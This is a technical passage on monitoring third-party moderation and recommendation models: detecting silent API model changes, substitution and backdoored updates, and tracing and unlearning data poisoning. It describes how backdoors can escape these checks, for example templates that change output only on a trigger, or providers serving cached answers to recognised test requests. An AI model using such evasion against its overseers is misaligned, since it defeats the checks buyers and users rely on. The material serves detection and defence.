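According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its free moderation service, so buyers who set their own score thresholds may have to recalibrate them. The guide's examples request "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can point to a different model after an upgrade. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Requesting a dated version is better where the provider still offers one, but the buyer has to trust the provider not to change the model behind that name.

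OpenAI promised in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". Small shifts are still possible, and they matter to a buyer with many posts near its threshold.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A buyer can do the same every day with a small reference set. Suppose it sends 500 posts twice on Monday and no score differs by more than 0.001 between the two runs. If it sends the same posts on Tuesday and 40 scores have moved by more than 0.05, the provider has almost certainly changed something, even if every decision is the same.

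This works less well for a bought recommender that learns from the buyer's own clicks, because its lists should change after each update. Exposure counts are better evidence for such a system.

### Log-probability tracking

Some buyers moderate posts by sending each one, along with a policy, to a general language model, which might reply with a single word such as "allowed". The model's probability for that word could fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the reply, but the buyer can see the fall if the provider also returns log probabilities.

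Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap test of whether a model has changed:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers that offer these return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request, because the numbers vary slightly even when the model doesn't change.
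3. Average each token's log probability over the earlier requests, and again over the later ones.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of averages are.
5. Check whether chance could produce a gap that large.

The measure in step 4 is the average absolute difference:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities in the earlier and later requests. If a token is missing from one reply, the test gives it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value cannot be higher.

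Suppose three tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.50 last week and have averages of −0.56, −1.11 and −2.53 now. The differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so $S$ is 0.06. The first token's probability has fallen from 61% to 57%.

Step 5 is a *permutation test*. If each period has ten replies, the tester mixes all twenty, splits them at random into two groups of ten and calculates $S$ again. If nothing has changed, the $S$ from the real split should be typical of those from random splits. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an $S$ of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and a change is the more likely explanation.

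Chauvin and colleagues tried this test on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. They had fine-tuned some copies, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared the test with two others that use only the model's text output. One compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, model equality testing, compares the wording of 50-token replies to 25 prompts.

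| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The margins of error for the two AUCs overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for the first and 0.802 to 0.944 for the second), so the algebra questions may detect changes nearly as well, but the difference in cost is much clearer.

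The researchers then used the method on 189 endpoints from ten providers, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They sent "x" every hour for more than four months and compared each day's replies with the previous day's. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected the model to stay the same.

Nobody has confirmed those 37 changes. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The monitor could also have missed gradual changes, because it compared each day only with the one before. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM (cumulative sum) as a possible alternative.

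### Detecting changes from text alone

Most providers don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers.

Their next method needs only the text of the replies. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. They call these *border inputs* and the method B3IT. A language model gives every token a raw score $z$, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly it favours the highest:

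$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$$

If the two tokens have equal scores, each appears about half the time. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 50.2% to 49.8%, and a tester would need well over 100,000 replies to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, and the second token almost never appears.

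B3IT finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. It records 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline. Each later check takes only three replies per prompt.

On altered copies of nine open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Log-probability tracking was slightly better than B3IT where it was available.

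B3IT also worked on live services. The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. Separately, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer using the smaller model for moderation would have been switched to the larger one under the same name.

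A buyer whose provider returns only "allowed" or "violation" could try the same idea with posts that get different answers on repeated requests. The published tests cover general language models, so it is unknown how well this would work for moderation.

An earlier approach looks at writing style. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had several language models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. This method suits models that write long replies, and it might reveal a general shift in tone that no single reply would show, but a one-word moderation decision contains too little text to measure style.

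### Checking that the provider runs the advertised model

When a provider hosts an open-weight model, the buyer can test for *substitution* by running the published weights itself and comparing its replies with the provider's. This test can find a wrong model on the first day, before the buyer has any history to compare with.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user prompts once to the provider and 100 times to a local copy of the model. They score every reply by how far down its tokens fall in the local model's list of likely next tokens. If the provider's reply scores higher than 73 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.73. The ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the two models are the same, and tend to bunch if they differ.

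The researchers varied the share of requests answered by an altered model from none to all and averaged the detection rate across those shares. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the altered model had a hidden instruction to ignore the safety rules, and 0.39 to 0.64 when it was a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was 0.05, the same rate at which the test falsely flags an unchanged model. The test is therefore not a reliable way for a platform to detect a small edit to the weights.

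Honest providers make detection harder because they run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, discourage repeated words or add their own instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. They measure how surprising each token of a reply is to a local copy of the advertised model, then compare the total with what that model would expect of its own writing:

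$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus its log probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predictions. The test first finds the temperature that brings the scores of all the replies closest to zero overall, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, and then counts the replies with $z$ above 3. For example, more than 7 such replies in 200 would raise an alarm for Qwen3.8-27B with short replies. The researchers set these limits by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

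The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total. The rank-based test and model equality testing detected none of the main substitutions at that rate when the researchers set those tests' limits to allow for the same configurations. Mei and colleagues work for the company that developed the best-performing test, and they adapted the competing tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

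When replies were long, their test almost never detected the previous release of Qwen served from its developer's own platform, even if that release answered a quarter of the requests.

Both substitution tests need the advertised model's weights. They could check a company that hosts Roblox Guard, for example, but they cannot test Perspective or OpenAI's moderation service.

### How a meaningless prompt can reveal a backdoored update

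Testing a model's decisions on ordinary posts will usually miss a backdoor, but log-probability tracking has a chance of detecting the update that installed it, because fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights at once. Training a model to pass posts that contain a certain phrase also slightly alters the calculations it performs on "x". For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the log probability of token $t$ after the prompt changes by roughly:

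$$\Delta \log p(t\mid \text{x})\approx \nabla_\theta \log p(t\mid \text{x})\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how sensitive the log probability is to each weight. The product is zero only if the effects of all the weight changes cancel out, which is unlikely unless someone arranges it. In the experiments, a single step of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations was often enough for detection.

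Neither study by Chauvin and colleagues tested a backdoored model, so this is inferred from how training works. An attacker could also train the model to keep its outputs on ordinary prompts unchanged, which would weaken the signal.

Small adapters are harder to detect than full fine-tuning. On one small model, a single training step with LoRA, a common type of adapter, changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of full fine-tuning. After 256 steps, LoRA had changed them about as much as one step of full fine-tuning, so an adapter trained for many steps may still be detectable.

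Some backdoors do not change a model's response to "x". The altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues built produced exactly the same text as the originals unless the trigger phrase was present, so a model behind such a template would return the same log probabilities as before. Loading code that adjusts one seller's scores after the model has finished would also leave those log probabilities unchanged.

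The test also cannot show whether a change is harmful. A large $S$ means that the model's next-token probabilities after a meaningless letter have changed a lot. An upgrade that makes moderation more accurate could cause this, and a backdoor might barely affect those probabilities. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, which was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer. This cheap test is therefore most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive one, such as checking the model against a labelled reference set that includes likely triggers.

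### False alarms from hardware and settings

A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter rounding. The permutation test allows for this noise as long as its distribution stays the same, but moving the service to new hardware can permanently shift the averages, which looks like a small change to the weights from outside.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run hourly, would raise about 440 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues instead required $S$ to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. These limits prevent most false alarms, but they also miss real changes too small to reach them.

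Formatting can also mislead a test. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing reported a difference every time for a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, and when the researchers put it back, the detection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

Audit results also depend on which settings the auditor treats as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left penalties for repeated words out of their list of legitimate configurations, they wrongly flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits.

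An alarm is worth investigating even if the weights are probably the same, because infrastructure bugs can also degrade a model's replies. In 2025, such bugs at Anthropic degraded replies from its Claude models for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If each request has a 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, a test of ten requests has a 17% chance of missing the fault.

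Changes to the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to a model before each conversation, can be just as serious. Three times in 2025, users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Providers that treat test requests differently

A provider could easily recognise an hourly request for one token after the letter "x". To hide a switch to a cheaper model, it could send those requests to the original model or return stored answers from it. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk more damage to the provider's reputation than an undisclosed update would. An outsider who has secretly corrupted the provider's model is less likely to control how the provider routes requests.

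Some providers block the one-token test, perhaps unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which made the test impossible there. The test still worked on OpenAI's own API.

Zhu and colleagues used real user conversations as test prompts because ordinary prompts are harder to recognise as tests. They did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked. A buyer can disguise its tests more easily because it already sends the provider thousands of real posts. It can save a random sample of these posts with their scores, then resend a few each day from the same account, mixed in with new posts. Exact repeats shouldn't stand out, since people also repost things.

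### Models compromised before the first test

Log-probability tracking and B3IT detect only differences from a baseline, so they miss any backdoor that was already in the provider's model when the buyer recorded that baseline.

A substitution test compares the provider's replies with replies generated from the published weights, so it can help detect whether the provider altered the model. If the published weights already contain a backdoor, the replies will match and the model will pass. The test can also miss a backdoor that the provider added if none of the test prompts contains the trigger.

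A buyer can also compare providers. Log-probability tracking can compare two endpoints that claim to serve the same open-weight model, although differences in hardware and settings will cause some false alarms. For a closed model, the buyer can run a competing service on the same posts and have people review a sample of the disagreements. Two services developed independently are unlikely to share a backdoor. But if both built their moderation models on the same open-weight model, they could have inherited the same fault and would agree on the posts it affects, so the comparison would miss it.

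## Finding the cause of an alarm and restoring the model

An alarm shows that a number has moved, but many things can move it. Investigators can save work by starting with the questions that are cheapest to answer:

1. Is the measurement right?
2. Did the inputs change?
3. Did the model change?
4. If the model changed, did the change come through its training data, its files, its code or its settings?

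The first step is to check the measurement, because a broken counter can look just like a more lenient model. If a logging job loses a quarter of all flags, a true flag rate of 2.0% appears as 1.5%. An engineer can recount the flags from the raw records, or compare what happened to a few hundred posts with what the log shows.

Somebody should also save the current model, its settings and a large sample of recent inputs straight away, because the next scheduled update may overwrite them.

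### Cross-replay

*Cross-replay* separates a change in the inputs from a change in the model. Engineers take posts from before and after the alarm and run both the old and the new model on all of them. Suppose this gives four flag rates:

| | Old posts | New posts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| New model | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The live flag rate fell from 2.0% to 1.4%. When the model stays the same and the posts change, the rate falls by 0.1 points. When the posts stay the same and the model changes, it falls by 0.5 points:

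$$2.0-1.4=\underbrace{(2.0-1.9)}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{(1.9-1.4)}_{\text{model}}=0.1+0.5$$

Changing the model first and the posts second gives the same split here, but it doesn't always. If the new model had flagged 2.0% of the old posts, the two models' flag rates would match on old posts and differ by 0.5 points on new ones. The new model would be mishandling something that appears only in the new posts, which could be new slang or a trigger that an attacker began using after the release. The next step would be to read the new posts on which the models disagree.

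Sample size matters more for measuring the effect of the inputs than the effect of the model. With 10,000 posts from each period, the 0.1-point difference between inputs has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so it could easily be chance. A million posts from each period would reduce the standard error to 0.02. The 0.5-point difference between models is much more reliable at either sample size because both models scored the same posts.

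As in a comparison before release, each model runs with its own files and settings, and engineers compare recommenders only on products that both models include. The inputs also have to be the same as they were at the time, so engineers need saved copies of shoppers' histories, which have grown since then.

### Data, files, code or settings

If cross-replay points to the model, comparing the file's digest with the one recorded at release is a quick next check. If they differ, the file has changed since somebody approved it. A match doesn't rule out poisoned training data, because retraining produces a new digest whether the data was clean or poisoned.

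Engineers can then put old parts back one at a time. They might run the new weights with the old threshold, then with the old chat template, then with the old code that adjusts scores. If restoring the old template raises the flag rate on old posts from 1.5% back to 2.0%, the template change caused the drop. They usually can't swap the tokenizer this way, because the weights depend on the one used in training.

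If none of this restores the old rate, the training data is the most likely cause. To test a suspect source, such as labels from one contractor, engineers retrain the model without it. They need to do this several times because retraining changes some decisions even when the data stays the same. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the published model. On about 30% of texts, at least two of the versions disagreed. Any two versions would disagree on fewer texts, but one post changing from passed to flagged is still very weak evidence about the source.

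Flag rates over many posts are steadier. Suppose five models trained on all the data flag between 1.46% and 1.55% of the reference posts, and five trained without the contractor's labels flag between 1.94% and 2.02%. If the labels made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that the second group would have the five highest rates. Engineers should also train a few models with the contractor's labels left in and an equal amount of data from a trusted source removed, to check whether having less data changed the rate.

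Testing each of 16 possible data sources separately five times takes 80 training runs. If a single source is responsible, engineers can find it in four rounds by leaving out half of the remaining candidates each time. If the problem persists after they remove every source, the most likely cause is the downloaded model on which they built their own.

### The Facebook ranking failure

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022). Facebook normally *downranks* posts from accounts that its outside fact-checkers have repeatedly found spreading misinformation, so that fewer people see them. During the surge, the feed distributed these posts instead, and the accounts' views rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

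The engineers couldn't find the root cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after first noticing it. Their investigation found that the system had also failed to demote probable nudity and violence, as well as Russian state media, which Facebook had promised to stop recommending after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the internal report, as many as half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk, though the number of harmful posts people actually saw would have been far smaller.

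Meta spokesman Joe Osborne confirmed the incident and said that the company had detected inconsistencies in downranking on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary rises in its internal metrics, and had traced them to a software bug. He said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics and did not apply to content that qualified for deletion. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) quotes him as saying that the report "vastly overstated" the bug. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, notes that Osborne also said, without giving data, that very few posts are eligible for downranking. The report and Osborne's statement could both be true, since a 30% rise for a small group of accounts might be barely noticeable across the whole feed.

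This was a fault, not an attack, and The Verge found no sign of malice. It still shows how much easier it is to notice a change than to explain it. According to the internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so a search limited to recent changes would have missed it. The flare-ups were also intermittent, so a replay on a day without one might have looked normal.

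Osborne's statement didn't explain how the bug worked, so it is hard to know whether cross-replay would have found it sooner. A replay that stopped at the model's scores could have missed the bug, because downranking changes a post's position after the model scores it. Engineers should replay the whole path from input to final position, using inputs saved during a surge.

### Tracing poisoned examples

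Once engineers suspect the training data, they need to find the bad examples in it. *Data attribution* estimates which training examples a particular decision depends on. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain and see whether the decision changes, but nobody can do that for millions of examples. Many methods use gradients as a shortcut:

$$\text{influence}(z,x)\approx\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x)$$

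Here $z$ is a training example, $x$ is the input with the suspicious decision, and $\ell$ is the model's loss, a measure of its error. The loss on $x$ is computed as if the suspicious decision were correct. If the product is large and positive, a training step on $z$ also pushes the model towards that decision on $x$.

This shortcut has performed poorly in recent tests on backdoors. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that gradient methods identified 11% to 22% of the poisoned examples, while random selection identified 10.5%. After researchers deleted the examples and retrained, the backdoor still worked about 80% of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of examples identified 49% on average, but the results varied greatly between runs.

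Other methods have done much better in simpler settings. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning instructions so that a trigger changed the sentiment of the model's replies. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, a method based on internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also reports near-perfect retrieval for images with a small pattern in one corner. In both studies, researchers already had an input that activated the backdoor. A platform may have to find one first, perhaps among posts that the old model flags and the new one passes.

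Investigators can also search outward from poisoned examples that they have already confirmed. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start with two confirmed poisons and 20 images verified as clean. They compare every other training image with these 22 and estimate the chance that it is poisoned:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The similarity between images $i$ and $j$ is $s_{ij}$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image. The scale $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate the score. With $\tau$ at 10, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all the clean images scores 0.85. The method removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

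On attacks aimed at a single image, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average while discarding no more than 2% of the training set. Between a third and a half of the discarded images were harmless, a small loss in a set of 50,000. On a second dataset, it found only 126 of 250 poisons. SAGE weakened backdoors but did not eliminate them, reducing the success rate of one from 91% to 13% and of another from 94% to 46%.

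The method wrongly removed about 200 images when the 20 clean examples covered every class equally, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers picked the examples at random. A moderation team that tried something similar should therefore include verified clean posts from every language and policy area, although Han and colleagues tested only images.

Finding even two confirmed poisons can be hard. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. For a recommender, investigators may find it easier to start from an unusual pair of items, because the logs list every account that interacted with both.

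### When some of the poison remains

Deleting the poisoned data and retraining works if investigators find all of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested partial removal by poisoning 1% of the training data of image classifiers, then retraining without the part that a developer might have identified. Retraining did not get rid of the harm even with 80% of the poison removed, which in a set of 50,000 images would leave 100 poisoned ones.

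*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that a model retrained on data that still contains some of the poison learns the same backdoor. A platform that has deleted 80% of the fake accounts should therefore not assume that it has removed 80% of their effect. It needs to test the retrained model on the trigger or promoted item that led to the investigation.

Selective Synaptic Dampening can do better than retraining in this situation. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, it removed a simple image backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but it failed completely when the attacker had instead swapped labels between two classes. Removing the backdoor also noticeably reduced accuracy. Schoepf and Foster's improved version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

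### Removing what a model has learned

Selective Synaptic Dampening is a form of *machine unlearning*, a group of methods meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed many of these methods so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. A platform under attack could use them to repair a model in minutes.

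Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. None consistently matched retraining from scratch on either images or film reviews, even though each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training.

How well further training on clean data repaired a model depended heavily on the type of attack. When 1,250 poisoned images lowered a classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%, a short period of this training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. It typically failed against attacks on particular images, even though overall accuracy looked normal.

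Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simple linear models. Poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves them in a direction that clean data barely affects. If $d$ is the change needed to undo the poison and $g$ is the direction of a training step on clean data, $g\cdot d$ is close to zero, so more training on clean data does little to undo the poison.

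Results for recommenders are just as uneven. *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026) added spam equal to 1% of the training data and compared seven unlearning methods with retraining. On one set of online shopping sessions, a method called SCIF came within 0.02% of the retrained model's ranking quality, while another method fell 99.9% below it. SCIF was the most reliable method overall.

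However, a model can have good ranking quality even if the promoted item hasn't returned to its normal place. *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the item appeared in top-ten lists and compared this with a model retrained on clean data. The paper's method, NAU, lowers the probability of the promoted item while protecting similar products. The figures below show the gap from the retrained model in percentage points on two Amazon datasets, so lower is better.

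| Treatment | Beauty products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| None (the poisoned model) | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Further training on clean data | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| SCIF | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Lowering the item's probability, then repairing | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| NAU | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Never recommending the item (calculated) | 0.07 | 0.07 |

SCIF left the item further from its normal exposure than doing nothing, though it kept about 95% of the retrained model's ranking quality. NAU came close to the clean level, but the clean model recommended the item in only 0.07% of cases (last row), so a model that never recommended it would do as well as NAU. These figures don't show whether a method restores a product's normal exposure or nearly bans it, and a near-ban would be unfair if the product has honest buyers.

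Unlearning one item can also make the model worse at recommending similar ones. In a generative recommender, related items can share part of their codes, so lowering one item's probability can lower the others' too. In a test on beauty products, the method that lowers an item's probability and then repairs the model kept 97% of the retrained model's quality overall, but only 87% for products whose codes shared the target's first token. NAU largely avoided this loss.

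Unlearning is attractive because it is fast. In a related test, where users asked a shop to forget certain purchases, NAU took 3.7 seconds and retraining took nearly five hours. But the European companies interviewed for *ERASE* said that their retraining takes at most a day, although they do it only weekly or monthly. A platform that can retrain in a day and roll back to a clean model in the meantime has little reason to risk unlearning. Unlearning makes more sense when retraining takes weeks or no clean older model exists.

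### Restoring the model

Restoration has five steps:

1. Roll back to an older model and pause automatic retraining.
2. Remove the poison, or replace the altered file.
3. Retrain from a clean starting point.
4. Decide the affected posts again.
5. Reset the monitoring baseline.

Rolling back to an older model is the fastest way to limit the harm, but it fails if that model has the same problem. Suppose poisoned clicks began on 1 March and an alarm goes off on 20 March. Last week's model has already learned from 12 days of poisoned clicks, so the platform has to go back to a model from February. If each update starts from the previous model's weights, retraining must also start from a February checkpoint. Otherwise the new model will keep some of what the old one learned from the poisoned clicks, even if its new data is clean. The platform also has to stop automatic retraining, because the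 next daily update would learn from the same poisoned logs.

Engineers can find the last good version by testing saved models on the inputs that revealed the problem. If every version after the first bad one is also bad, a binary search through 64 daily versions takes only six tests. If the problem came from a downloaded model that the platform has used all along, every version will fail and the platform needs a different base model. Restoring older code may not help either. In the Facebook case, going back a year from October 2021 would have restored software with the same bug.

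Deleting fake accounts does not undo what real customers did because of them. In the earlier example, 20 fake accounts raised the similarity between an obscure item T and a popular item A from 0.02 to 0.17. Suppose the shop then recommends T to people who own A, and 30 of them buy it. After the shop deletes the fake accounts, T has 50 buyers, A has 400, and 32 people have bought both:

$$\frac{32}{\sqrt{50\times400}}\approx0.23$$

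The similarity is now higher than when the fake accounts alone supported it, and every purchase in the calculation is genuine. To undo the promotion, the shop also has to leave purchases that came from the poisoned recommendations out of training, which brings the similarity back to 0.02. Some of those customers may really have wanted T, so the shop could then show it to a small random group of A's owners and learn from their response.

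Restoring a moderation model doesn't correct the decisions the bad model made. If a platform receives a million posts a day and the bad model's flag rate was 0.5 percentage points too low for 20 days, it passed about 100,000 posts that the old model would have flagged. Engineers can run the restored model on everything from that period and send reviewers the posts on which the two models' decisions differ, starting with those still getting views. Wrongly removed posts need the same review, as do any penalties against the people who posted them.

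Letting one retrained model reverse all these decisions automatically would be risky. Gomez and colleagues found that models sometimes disagreed even on texts that human annotators had judged unanimously, so the platform might replace one set of arbitrary decisions with another. The platform could automatically reverse only the decisions on which several retrained models agree, and leave the rest to people. The corrected decisions should also replace the old labels before the next training run.

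Finally, engineers should leave the affected period out of the monitoring baseline and restart any running totals from zero. They should also add the attack to the reference set, in a form that tests more than the exact examples they found.

### Records to keep beforehand

None of this is possible without records that someone has to start keeping before the alarm.

| Record | What it makes possible |
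|---|---|
| A random sample of inputs as the model received them, with scores, decisions and model version | Checking the measurement and running cross-replay |
| Every released model with its tokenizer, configuration, template, code, thresholds and digests | Swapping parts and rolling back |
| Snapshots of the training data, with each example's source, account and date | Tracing poison and retraining without it |
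| Labels with the reviewer or labelling model and the policy version | Separating bad labels from policy changes |
| Training code, settings and random seeds | Repeating a training run |
| What each person was shown, where on the page and by which model | Finding clicks that a poisoned model caused |
| Dates of every change to code, settings and policies | Matching an alarm to a release |

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for finding malicious participants in federated learning typically rely on gradients saved during training. Saving gradients for every example would take a huge amount of storage. Checkpoints saved at regular intervals need much less, and engineers can use them to recalculate some of the gradients later.

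Anyone who might have caused the problem should not be able to alter the records. If the account that runs training jobs can also edit old snapshots, an attacker who takes over that account can change the evidence. Write-once storage under a separate account prevents this. The storage must still allow lawful deletion, because people can ask a platform to erase their data. The platform can log each deletion without keeping the deleted data, so investigators know why a replay no longer matches the original run exactly.
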